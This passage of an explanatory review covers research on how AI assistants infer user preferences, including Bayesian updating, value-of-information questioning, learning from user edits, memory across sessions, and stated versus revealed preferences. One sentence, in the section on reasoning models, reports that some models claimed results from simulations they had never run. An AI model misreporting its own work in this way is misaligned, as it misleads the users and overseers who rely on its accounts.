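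The researchers also calculated the best flight from the preferences that the probes had recovered. For the model with Bayesian teaching, this raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant from 84% to 86%, so its recommendations already used nearly everything that the probes could find. For the model with oracle teaching, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so that model had learned things about the user that its recommendations did not use.

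These results are good evidence that Bayesian teaching does more than train a model to copy answers, but they do not identify a single internal record of the user. Changing the model's internal activity at one point did not affect its recommendations. The recommendations changed only when the researchers altered that activity across eight layers and 33 consecutive tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes).

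### Inferring a preference without acting on it

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between inferring and using preferences in untrained models. They tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024 on film ratings. A model sees 50 ratings by a new user, one at a time, along with the average ratings that four types of user give each film. It then has to say which type the user is and predict the user's rating of another film. The model isn't given titles or genres, so it can't rely on what it already knows about the films.

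The researchers measured the distance between each model's probabilities and the correct Bayesian ones, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 means no overlap. The largest Llama model was better than the smallest at identifying the type of user (a distance of 45 against 61) but worse at predicting the rating (53 against 28). The Qwen models showed the same pattern. Reminding a model which user type it had inferred improved some predictions modestly.

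Part of this gap may come from the test itself, because the Bayesian calculation used the full spread of ratings for each type of user, while the models received only averages. A model given only a four-star average for a film can't tell whether nearly everyone of that type gives it four or whether opinions are split between three and five. The larger models may also have been overconfident, as they often were when estimating how often a biased coin lands heads in another of Samanta and colleagues' tests. A model can identify the right type of user and still score badly if it puts almost all of its probability on one rating.

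A 2026 benchmark by Xu, Yang and colleagues, in *Inferring the Unspoken*, separates the two kinds of failure more directly and tests newer models. It covers 290 household preferences, such as washing fruit before cutting it. An AI agent sees three demonstrations of how a person does things, then receives an incomplete instruction such as "prepare an apple" in a new room. In the main experiments, the agent plans in one of three ways:

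- directly from the demonstrations
- after first putting the inferred preference into words
- after being given the correct preference

Xu and colleagues counted how many steps they would have to add, remove or replace to turn the agent's plan into the correct one. These are the results for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model that read written logs of the demonstrations instead of watching video:

| Kind of preference | Length of correct plan | Errors when planning directly | Errors after stating the preference | Errors when given the preference |
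|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to handle or where to put things | 15.8 | 6.1 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| What order to do tasks in | 35.9 | 21.9 | 12.5 | 9.8 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-v4-pro had similar results. Xu and colleagues conclude that the agents fail mainly at inferring preferences, not at planning, but this is only partly true of GPT-5.5. For handling and placement, having GPT-5.5 state the preference first removed more than half of the errors, and it named 92% of these preferences correctly when asked. In many cases it could evidently infer the preference but did not do so unprompted, and the instructions for direct planning had not mentioned preferences. For task order, most of the errors that remained after GPT-5.5 stated the preference persisted when it was given the correct one, so planning was the larger remaining problem.

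The demonstrations also helped much more with some preferences than with others. Without them, GPT-5.5 identified 82% of handling and placement preferences, presumably because many are common sense, but only 19% of preferences about order. With demonstrations, it identified 78% of preferences about order. Similarly, a travel assistant can guess that a new client likes low fares, but has to learn from experience that the client always books the hotel before the flight.

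Inferring preferences from video was harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from still frames, identified 63% of handling and placement preferences and 52% of preferences about order. The task is easier in this respect for a booking assistant, which can read its user's choices as text.

### Models that reason before answering

The flat scores in the flight task came from models that answered without the long reasoning phase that newer models can use. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how much such reasoning helps. In one task, a model runs up to six experiments to work out which of eight invented protein classes a sample belongs to. The instructions give the prior and the exact probability of each result for each class, so the correct posterior can be calculated after each experiment.

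The main test covered five models from 2024 to 2026. Without reasoning, all five were soon far from the correct posterior, and they finished with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than an ideal Bayesian program. The three models that had a reasoning mode, all from 2026, came close to the correct posterior with reasoning on, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal program.

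A harder version had no exact formula for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, did poorly on it with reasoning alone. Models correctly identified the need for a simulation, but some reported results from simulations they had never run. Once Gemini could execute Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal program.

The protein task is easier than booking flights in that its instructions supply everything Bayes' rule needs, while a travel assistant has to judge how common each taste is and how reliably its user chooses. After making those judgements, though, a model that can write code could program something like the Bayesian Assistant in a few lines. The low scores Qiu and colleagues report for untrained models are therefore best read as findings about models from 2024 and 2025. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether reasoning models would also benefit from Bayesian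 teaching.

Reasoning may not keep an assistant consistent from one conversation to the next. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above 95% or above 90% with critics. Across separate conversations, the answers usually contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. Since a traveller's bookings may be months apart, an assistant should probably keep a record of its conclusions about the user instead of forming them again each time. Filbry and colleagues recommend something similar for AI systems that do science.

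### When a question is worth its cost

Even an assistant that updates perfectly will sometimes be unsure what to book. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that it should ask a question only if the answer is likely to improve the booking by more than the question costs the user. The value of a question $q$ is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,\max_a \text{EU}(a \mid y) \;-\; \max_a \text{EU}(a)$$

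Here $y$ is a possible answer, $a$ is a possible booking, and EU is the expected reward under the assistant's current probabilities. The first term is the expected reward of the best booking after the assistant hears the answer, and the second is the expected reward of the best booking now.

In the earlier example with three possible travellers, the assistant could, after two bookings, book a cheap flight with an expected reward of 0.72 or a nonstop with 0.64. If one question would reveal which traveller it was serving, it could book the cheap flight for the price-minded traveller and the nonstop for the other two, which would raise the expected reward to about 0.87. The assistant should ask the question if the burden on the user is smaller than this gain of 0.15. If the cheap flight were the best choice for all three travellers, the question would add nothing, however unsure the assistant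 was about which one it was serving. In that case, a rule of asking whenever confidence in the user's tastes is low would waste the user's time.

Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, estimate the probabilities and imagine how the user might answer. In one test, a version of the flight task with eight features, the model saw five past choices and could ask questions before predicting the sixth. Other tests involved guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses and shopping. Across these tests, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task.

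The method was less successful when the penalty for asking a question was high. In a game that combined animals and illnesses, Gemini scored 5.0 points with the method at a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.7 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.4, compared with 2.3 for a well-chosen confidence threshold. At 0.20, it scored −1.0, while never asking would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the method should do at least as well on average as never asking, because it asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. Gemini therefore probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

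A designer also has to decide how heavily to penalize each question the assistant asks. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, but a traveller who gladly answers the first may be annoyed by the fifth.

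## Learning from edits and corrections across sessions

An assistant can also learn without asking questions, because users correct its work anyway. They delete a paragraph from a summary, or reply that an email sounds too stiff. These corrections are harder to interpret than a choice among three flights, because no program can list everything the user could have written instead. Most recent systems therefore have a language model explain the correction and save the explanation as a note for next time, rather than calculating probabilities over weights.

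### From an edit to a written note

The usual procedure has six steps. Suppose a user keeps shortening the summaries that an assistant writes.

1. The assistant writes a draft. It has no notes about the user yet, so it summarises a supplier's annual report in 200 words.
2. The user corrects the draft by deleting the two opening paragraphs, which describe the company, and keeps the other 80 words.
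3. The assistant looks for a preference that would explain the correction and settles on "prefers short summaries".
4. It stores this note, usually with some record of the document that prompted it.
5. When a similar document arrives, it retrieves the note and follows it. The next summary has only 80 words, but half of them describe the company, so the user cuts those too. The assistant concludes that the user wants summaries even shorter.
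6. When a correction contradicts the note, the assistant revises it. Here that happens when the assistant summarises a contract in 40 words and the user asks where the termination clause went.

This user wanted summaries to leave out background on companies they already knew, not to be short. Both explanations fit the first edit, just as a liking for JetBlue and a dislike of layovers can both explain the same booking. A Bayesian assistant would have kept both and used the later edits to decide between them. A written note usually records only one explanation and leaves out how uncertain it was, so the assistant later treats its guess as a fact.

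### Counting the edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced this procedure as a framework called PRELUDE and a method called CIPHER. PRELUDE measures success by how much the user has to edit. In round $t$ the assistant writes $y_t$ and the user turns it into $y'_t$. The total cost over $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t)$$

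where $\Delta_{\text{edit}}$ is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to get from one text to the other. This is only a rough measure of effort. Deleting a paragraph of 120 tokens costs 120 and takes a second, while correcting one wrong figure costs very little and may require rereading the source.

For each new document, CIPHER finds up to five similar past documents, condenses their notes on the user's preferences into one, and writes a draft that follows it. If the user then edits the draft substantially, CIPHER prompts the language model to infer the user's preferences from the edit. If the user changes almost nothing, CIPHER treats this as confirmation of the note it just used and stores that note.

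Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and also played the user, whose preferences depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia pages and playful storytelling for news. The assistant did not know the document's type. The table shows the total size of the user's edits, in tokens.

| Assistant | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
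| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One general note, from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| CIPHER (best version for each task) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Knows the true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced edits by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The assistant with one general note did worse on summaries than an assistant that learned nothing, presumably because it applied what it had learned from one type of document to all the others.

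The email result looks better than it is. There were four types of email, and only about 26% of the past emails CIPHER retrieved were of the right type, roughly what random retrieval would achieve. CIPHER therefore can't have gained much from matching preferences to situations. The simulated user's wishes for emails included "clear", "positive" and "respectful", so a general note probably satisfied most of them. For summaries, where the types differed more, retrieval was right in 66% to 82% of cases, but the reduction in editing was smaller.

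Most of CIPHER's failures came from notes that captured only part of a preference. It often wrote "concise" where the user wanted short sentences, and when it condensed several notes, "second-person narrative" could become "narrative". Its instructions were to describe the user's "generic preference" in a short phrase, which may have contributed to this. The note "concise" would not help the user in the example above, since it doesn't specify what to leave out.

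### Drafts that shape the edits

*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz et al., 2024) objects that a draft influences the person who edits it. In its demonstration, an assistant wrongly assumes that its user likes a question-and-answer format and summarises an article about hot dogs that way. The user, who wants a style for young children, makes the wording childlike but leaves the questions in place. When the same user summarises the article from scratch, they write two plain paragraphs with no questions.

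The assistant's mistake remains in the user's own text, where it looks like a preference. CIPHER would be especially vulnerable if the user then accepted the next question-and-answer draft unchanged, because it would count this as confirmation. But the user in the demonstration was a language model, and one example can't establish how often people anchor on drafts in this way. The original work also has limited evidence from people, since Gao and colleagues had only three people edit CIPHER's summaries and told them which preferences to follow.

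Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also criticise edit distance as a measure. They had GPT-4o write two haikus about hot dogs from identical instructions and a plain sentence from different instructions. By edit distance, the first haiku was slightly closer to the plain sentence than to the other haiku.

In the replacement benchmark, PLUME, the user and the assistant each write their own version instead of the user editing the assistant's draft, and the assistant learns by comparing the two. This prevents the assistant's draft from anchoring the user's writing, but it is much less convenient, because someone who has just written a whole summary doesn't need another. In practice, the samples would have to be texts the user had written for other reasons, such as old emails.

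PREDICT also changes how the assistant infers a preference. After inferring one, the assistant writes a new draft that follows it and compares the draft with the user's text, up to three times. In the running example, the assistant would write a short summary, find that it still described the company while the user's version did not, and add "leave out company background" to its note. PREDICT then splits the note into parts, so it can discard "short" and keep the rest. It scores each part from −2 to 2 by how well the user's earlier texts support it, and drops parts that average below 0.25.

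PREDICT scored 41 points higher than CIPHER on the writing tasks, on a scale where 0 is an assistant without notes and 100 is one that knows the true preferences. Most of this difference comes from better prompts, since a version that worked like CIPHER but used PREDICT's prompts scored only about ten points below PREDICT.

A follow-up paper, *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), tested a revised method, PROSE, with four models from 2024 and scored how well their writing matched the user's preferences, again from −2 to 2. CIPHER averaged 0.14 and PROSE 1.07. On average, both methods' notes worked less well than showing the model the user's past texts, which scored 1.37. Combining the texts with PROSE's notes scored 1.49. The notes lost information that the texts contained, particularly about formats such as a tweet,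 which PROSE tended to describe as a list of features like hashtags and emojis. With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, PROSE's notes did slightly better than the texts alone (1.35 against 1.32).

Notes have practical advantages even where they are less accurate. PROSE's notes took up about a tenth as much of the prompt as the past texts did, and users can read and correct them. A user who finds "prefers short summaries" on a settings page can fix it in seconds if it is wrong, while the assistant might need several more edits to work out the right preference.

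### Twenty sessions with the same user

*MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant becomes a better partner over a series of conversations, whereas PRELUDE and PLUME measure one piece of writing at a time. The benchmark has 100 simulated users, each with a persona and three preferences about how an assistant should behave. One user may want replies of at most three sentences, while another may want a single step at a time with a pause for confirmation. Each user brings 20 problems from each of five standard tests in mathematics, logic, general knowledge and medicine, with one problem per session.

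Only the user can see the problem, so the assistant has to ask about it before helping. They have at most ten exchanges. The user keeps a draft answer that the assistant can't see, improves it only when a reply is both helpful and in the preferred style, and complains when the style is wrong. Mehri and colleagues measure how often the final draft is correct, how often the user complains and how long the conversation lasts.

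The assistant's memory is a page of notes. After each session, the assistant reviews the conversation, identifies what the user wanted and rewrites the notes. It reads all the notes at the start of the next session, and before each reply a separate step selects the relevant ones. After 20 sessions the notes averaged 216 tokens, about a hundredth of the length of the conversations they were drawn from.

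Mehri and colleagues also trained two small models to write better notes, using the user's complaints as the training signal because each complaint reveals a preference that the notes should include. For each conversation, the model writes eight reviews. Another language model scores them on how fully they cover the complaints without inventing anything, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write reviews like the highest-scoring ones.

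The table shows average results across the five tests for models from 2024 and 2025. The arrows go from results without memory to results with memory and, for the two small models, to results with both memory and training.

| Model | Correct answers | Complaints per session |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.2% → 35.2% → 39.6% | 2.67 → 2.62 → 2.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% → 35.5% → 36.8% | 2.63 → 2.11 → 1.85 |
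| gpt-oss-20b | 42.4% → 45.5% | 3.00 → 2.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.8% → 46.4% | 2.98 → 1.96 |

Complaints fell fastest in the first five sessions. Memory alone did almost nothing for Qwen, so the quality of the notes evidently matters. Llama 3.3 70B also did better with these notes than with Mem0, an existing memory system. Mem0 mostly stored facts from the conversations, such as advice the assistant had given, and little about how the user liked to work.

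In other tests, Llama 3.3 70B reached the correct answer in 62% of sessions with users who had no style preferences. Preferences therefore lowered its accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and memory restored fewer than five of those points. When Mehri and colleagues gave the model each user's true preferences, it was right about as often as with its own notes (46.3%), but users still complained 1.6 times per session. Many of the remaining complaints therefore arose because the model did not follow preferences it had been given. Qiu and colleagues found a similar failure to apply available preference information in Gemma's flight recommendations.

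The simulated users are much stricter than people. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that someone who likes three-sentence replies can still learn from a four-sentence one, so the benchmark exaggerates how much ignoring a style preference harms the work. The simulated users also say exactly what is wrong. Once they complain, their preference is no longer unstated, and the assistant only has to remember it and apply it to a new problem. Learning from a user who silently deletes paragraphs is harder because the assistant has to infer the preference from the deletions.

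### Nineteen people, three sessions

Mehri and colleagues also recruited 19 volunteers from their university, all with backgrounds in computer science or electrical engineering. Each worked through four series of three sessions. Two series contained only programming tasks, and the other two combined writing, mathematics and programming. The assistant had a memory in only one series of each type.

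The participants adopted set preferences, such as wanting pseudocode before code or variable names in camelCase, and had to make sure that the assistant followed them. They could add preferences of their own. After each session they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, with these averages:

| Series | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, with memory | 3.42 | 4.11 | 3.89 |
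| Programming, without memory | 3.79 | 2.74 | 2.63 |
| Mixed tasks, with memory | 3.63 | 3.79 | 4.26 |
| Mixed tasks, without memory | 3.37 | 3.21 | 2.53 |

By the third session, conversations were also shorter with memory than without it, at 6.3 turns versus 10.1 for programming and 4.7 versus 7.1 for mixed tasks. Much of the difference in satisfaction came from ratings falling without memory. People apparently disliked repeating themselves, and the instructions required this even when they might not have bothered in ordinary use.

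The ratings of how well the assistant followed preferences are less informative because the scale favours assistants with memory. A score of 3 meant that the assistant followed every preference after hearing it. Higher scores required it to do so unprompted, which an assistant without memory could manage only by luck.

With memory, satisfaction in the programming series peaked in the second session and then dipped, so three sessions are too few to tell whether the improvement would last. All twelve sessions together took about an hour and a half, so the assistant had to remember preferences only for minutes. Most of the preferences were borrowed, with the same drawbacks as the invented preferences in FLIGHTPREF. Participants noticed that restating a preference worked better than relying on the assistant's memory of it. Some felt that the assistant was less personal when the tasks were mixed,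 although its average ratings in the last session were higher in the mixed series. That series used only general preferences, which may have been easier to satisfy than rules about variable names.

### Asking before, correcting after

The assistants described so far learn mainly after making a mistake. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) describe PAHF, a method that combines learning from mistakes with asking questions. Before acting, the assistant checks its notes and asks the user if the notes don't show what the user wants. After acting, it accepts a correction and updates the notes.

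Asking a question helps when the assistant recognises that it doesn't know a preference, but an outdated note requires a correction from the user, because the assistant is confident and sees no reason to ask. In Liang and colleagues' example, an assistant learns that Kate's favourite drink is Coke and brings her one when she is sleepy, although she prefers tea then. Later she switches to coffee, and the assistant keeps bringing tea until she corrects it.

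Liang and colleagues prove a bound on the number of mistakes. Suppose there are $T$ tasks, the user's preferences change $K$ times, and the assistant's notes leave a fraction $\gamma$ of the tasks ambiguous. If the assistant asks $k$ questions on each ambiguous task, and each question divides the possibilities evenly among $m$ answers, the expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to

$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}$$

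With 100 tasks, 30 of them ambiguous, asking two questions with three possible answers each reduces the second term from 30 to about 3. Asking questions never reduces the first term. The proof assumes that one correction is enough to repair the notes, but one was not enough for the user who kept cutting company descriptions.

In the experiments, GPT-4o assisted simulated users who each had an original and a changed set of preferences. The assistant learned the first set, took a test without feedback, and then repeated both steps with the second. The table shows the percentage of test tasks it got right before and after the change.

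| Feedback during learning | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 32.3 → 44.8 | 27.8 → 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 → 35.7 | 34.4 → 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 → 68.3 | 38.9 → 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 → 68.8 | 41.3 → 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the assistant that could only ask questions eventually did worse than one with no memory, because it relied on its old notes and stopped asking. Corrections alone worked nearly as well as both kinds of feedback together. Questions helped mainly by preventing mistakes while the assistant was still learning. Corrections were also unusually informative in the shopping test, where a program named the exact feature that made a product unacceptable.

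*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a method that tries to minimize both the questions it asks and the notes it keeps. CLIPR studies some example tasks, asks the user about whatever would affect those tasks, and condenses the answers into a short numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". It then asks nothing more unless its accuracy drops unusually far below its past average. It adopts a revised rule only if the new list does at least as well as the old one on decisions it has already made.

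Averaged over several language models, CLIPR chose the user's preferred action 83%, 48% and 67% of the time on three sets of household and robot tasks, compared with 73%, 44% and 58% for the better of two versions of CIPHER. CLIPR also needed up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than methods that learn from continual feedback, and 30 people who tried it rated it as taking less effort than one of those methods.

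The check on past decisions would protect Kate from an assistant that overreacts to one complaint. It would also make the assistant slower to adapt when a preference really changes, because a rule that fits Kate's new taste for coffee conflicts with all her earlier choices of tea. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay the same while the assistant is in use.

### Preferences that belong to one situation

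Many wrong notes are correct for some situations but too broad for others. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 756 interaction histories built around this problem. In one, a simulated researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing a paper with Dr. Chen, who has objected to newer ones, and computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. The researcher never states these preferences outright but hints at them by criticising successive replies. After eight such conversations, the researcher makes a new request that mentions one of the two colleagues, and the model has to work out which preference applies.

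A third of the histories include an opposite preference in another situation, as with the two colleagues. In another third, the user previously held the opposite preference in the same situation. Kim and colleagues break each preference into separate requirements and score a model's answer by precision (how much of what it inferred was right) and recall (how much of the true preference it found). None of the ten models exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall. Models that inferred preferences better also tended to write replies that better satisfied those preferences, with a correlation of 0.76.

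The newest models tested on CUPID, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, date from early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. GPT-5.5 inferred most of the preferences in Xu and colleagues' household benchmark, although the evidence there was more direct than the hints in CUPID.

The histories in CUPID are also short, at about 8,000 tokens. Longer histories can provide more evidence, but they can also make a model perform worse. When Mehri and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the full record of its earlier sessions on medical problems, which grew to about 23,000 tokens, it answered 44% correctly, compared with 46% with no record and 50% with its own short notes. With the full record, it often lost track of the conversation. A newer model might handle the full record better, but it would still have to find the few remarks that revealed a preference.

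The obvious remedy is to keep the situation in the note, which requires deciding how much detail to include. "Leave out company background in supplier reports" is safer than "prefers short summaries", but it doesn't help with a report about a customer the user knows just as well. "Leave out what the user already knows" would cover both cases, but the assistant would have to keep track of what the user knows, and a record of deleted paragraphs doesn't contain that information.

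## Choices compared with written instructions

Users can write an instruction, such as "cheap flights, but no long layovers", instead of leaving an assistant to guess what they want from actions like deleting a paragraph. This helps only if they can describe what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI agent predicts people better from their written instructions or from their past choices.

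### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

The participants were American adults recruited online. Each chose between two lotteries 13 times, with statistics such as the average payment shown for each lottery. They then spent at least a minute writing a prompt for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them, with their 13 choices still in view. Finally, they made 13 new choices. Ellis and Huang did not tell participants that these new choices would be compared with the agents' choices, since participants might then have followed their own prompts.

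Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received the first 13 choices, and the other received only the prompt. Before making the new choices, participants decided which agent should act for them.

Everyone earned $5 for finishing, plus a bonus based on one of four sets of decisions about the new lotteries. The participant made one set, each of the two agents made another, and the fourth came from whichever agent the participant had picked. A computer drew a set at random, then one decision from it, and played the chosen lottery for real money. A careless prompt could therefore leave someone with a gamble they would have refused. The preferences were the participants' own, unlike in experiments based on induced value theory.

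Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang excluded six whose prompts were uninformative (one wrote "select A") and 23 who had pasted text into theirs. The table shows how often each agent picked the same lottery as the remaining 267 participants.

| What the agent received | Matched choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The participant's prompt | 71% |
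| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Most of this accuracy comes from knowing what people in general prefer. The prompt added about six points to that baseline, and the choices added about nine.

Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the prompt. In most of the easy questions, one lottery was plainly better, so nearly everyone answered alike and the answers revealed little about the individual. Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model of risk-taking, with a softmax choice rule, to each person's 13 choices. The model predicted 75% of the new choices correctly, so Claude used the choices about as well as a conventional statistical method would.

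The prompts fell short mainly because of what participants left out. When Claude wrote a prompt from the same choices, under the same instructions, the gap between the agent with the prompt and the agent with the choices was no longer statistically significant. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants'. Participants wrote "highest" and "chance" much more often, while Claude wrote more about expected value. But when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its prompts did no better than the participants' (71%), although GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it read Claude's.

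### Who gains from showing instead of telling

The agent with the choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the largest advantage for people whose decisions departed from expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. Suppose someone takes a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. If $u$ is the value they put on money and $u(0) = 0$, the first choice implies

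$$u(30) > 0.8\,u(40), \quad \text{and so} \quad 0.25\,u(30) > 0.2\,u(40)$$

The second choice contradicts this. Many people choose this way, a pattern first described by the economist Maurice Allais. Ellis and Huang tested each participant for four such departures. Each departure a participant showed lowered the prompt-based agent's accuracy by 4.1 points and the choice-based agent's by 2.6. The two agents did about equally well for participants who showed none. People who give certainty special weight may find that hard to explain, but it still affects their choices.

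The 46–28 split is weaker evidence of differences between people than it looks. The agents disagreed on only a quarter of the questions, about three per person, so luck had a large effect on which agent came out ahead. If choices had the same small advantage for everyone, chance would still produce a split of roughly 47% to 31%, with 22% tied.

Participants were poor at judging which agent would do better for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly more than half. Most (82%) picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate. Those who picked the prompt-based agent thought it was more accurate, when on average it was less accurate. Those who picked the choice-based agent were right on average but greatly overestimated the difference. Always picking the choice-based agent would have been right for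 62%. However, participants had not seen either agent make a decision, whereas users of a real assistant see its mistakes and can revise their opinion.

### What a three-point gap is worth

A gap of three percentage points amounts to one extra correct decision in about 33. For a booking assistant, that gain could easily matter less than the convenience of typing a sentence.

The experiment also favoured choices in two ways. First, most of the new lotteries were slight variations on the old ones, so past choices were unusually relevant. If a traveller who has only booked business trips now wants a family holiday, their past bookings would not reveal the difference, but they could explain it in a prompt. Second, Ellis and Huang scored both agents on how well they predicted people's choices, which treats those choices as correct. Someone who wrote "take the higher average payment" and then took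 a safer lottery may have made a mistake, and might prefer an agent that followed the rule. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences can be unclear when their choices and instructions differ, for example because of impatience.

Lotteries also differ from most of what an assistant handles. A few numbers fully describe a lottery, whereas a choice between two draft emails depends on features that nobody has listed. Without such a list, preferences could be even harder to put into words, but it could also be harder for an agent to tell which features led the user to choose one draft over the other.

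Unlike Ellis and Huang, FLIGHTPREF found that users' wording revealed more than their choices. This is probably because its users only had to describe preferences they could see on the screen, while its model had to guess their choices. In Ellis and Huang's study, participants had to work out their own attitude to risk, and the agent saw exactly what they chose.

An assistant can use both sources, but it has to decide which to follow when they conflict. Given both, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of the cases where the two pointed to different lotteries, and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. The three-point gap implies that the choices were right in about 56% of Claude's conflicts, so Claude more often followed the slightly less accurate source. That may still be sensible, since a user who has written "never book Delta" would probably be annoyed if the assistant overruled them because of two old Delta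 bookings.

### Urgent emails and laborious ones

People may also be wrong about what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, researchers from Microsoft and MIT asked 50 people who handle email at work when they would want AI to draft a reply. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to generate 16 situations covering every combination of four features: urgent or not, laborious or quick to answer, from a more or less important sender, and routine or new. Each participant saw 15 pairs of situations and picked the email in each pair that they would rather have help with.

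Effort was the only feature that reliably predicted these choices. Its correlation with how strongly participants preferred help was 0.60, while the correlation for urgency was about zero. Yet when participants ranked the features afterwards, they put urgency first. Urgency appeared in 20% of the reasons they gave right after each choice, but 66% of participants mentioned it when they looked back at the end.

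The researchers then tested three fixed rules for predicting the choices:

| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Participants' choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Relying on what people said was therefore slightly worse than ignoring it. The researchers conclude that assistants should learn from which suggestions people accept rather than from a settings page.

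They describe the result as a "complete preference inversion", which is too strong. Urgency had an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, so participants considered the two almost equally important, and weights of 40% and 30% exaggerate the difference. The last rule also had an advantage because its weights came from the same 750 comparisons it was predicting. A machine-learning model tested on comparisons it had not seen scored 60.5%, which was still significantly better than the rule based on rankings. The ranking question was also ambiguous. It asked what makes an email "worth drafting" without mentioning AI, so some participants may have ranked what makes an email deserve a reply.

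The participants also had to imagine being a project manager at a large technology company, in situations involving that manager's director, colleagues and deadlines. Their choices were guesses about what they would want in someone else's job, and nobody received a draft. The study is reasonable evidence that people's explanations can differ from their choices, but weaker evidence about when those 50 people would want help with their own email.

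### Preferences made on the spot

Comparing choices with written instructions to see which reflects a user's preference more accurately assumes that the user has a settled preference. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Slovic argues that people often have no such preference until someone asks for it. He borrows a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "They ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the research best fits the third umpire's view.

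His main evidence is an effect that he and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated in several studies, including one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers considered two bets, in chips worth 25 cents each:

- **The safer bet:** an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24
- **The riskier bet:** a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one asked more for the riskier one. This would not happen if prices and choices both measured how much someone values a bet.

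This probably happens because naming a price in money draws attention to the amounts of money on offer. Such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect with real incentives and other controls, but failed. Other economists eventually eliminated it in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent.

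Lichtenstein and Slovic's book *The Construction of Preference* describes people as sometimes building preferences from "whatever cues are available". A traveller might say that avoiding a connection is worth $40 and then pay $90 extra for a nonstop, without being mistaken either time. An assistant choosing flights should probably give more weight to the user's past flight choices than to prices the user named, because those choices are closer to the decision it has to make. It should also record how the options were presented, because a user who chose from a list sorted by price may have cared more about price than they would have if the same flights had been sorted by arrival time.

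On this view, past choices can still predict choices in similar settings, as they did for Ellis and Huang. But an assistant can misjudge what a user wants if it applies a preference from one setting to another where the user would have formed a different preference.

### Choices that people never made

In the first experiment on choice blindness, in 2005, participants looked at pairs of photographs and picked the more attractive face. The experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand them the rejected one instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had. *Magic on the Menu* describes a version in which supermarket customers tasted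 two jams or teas and said which they preferred. The experimenters used double-ended jars to switch the samples, and customers unknowingly explained why they preferred the one they had turned down.

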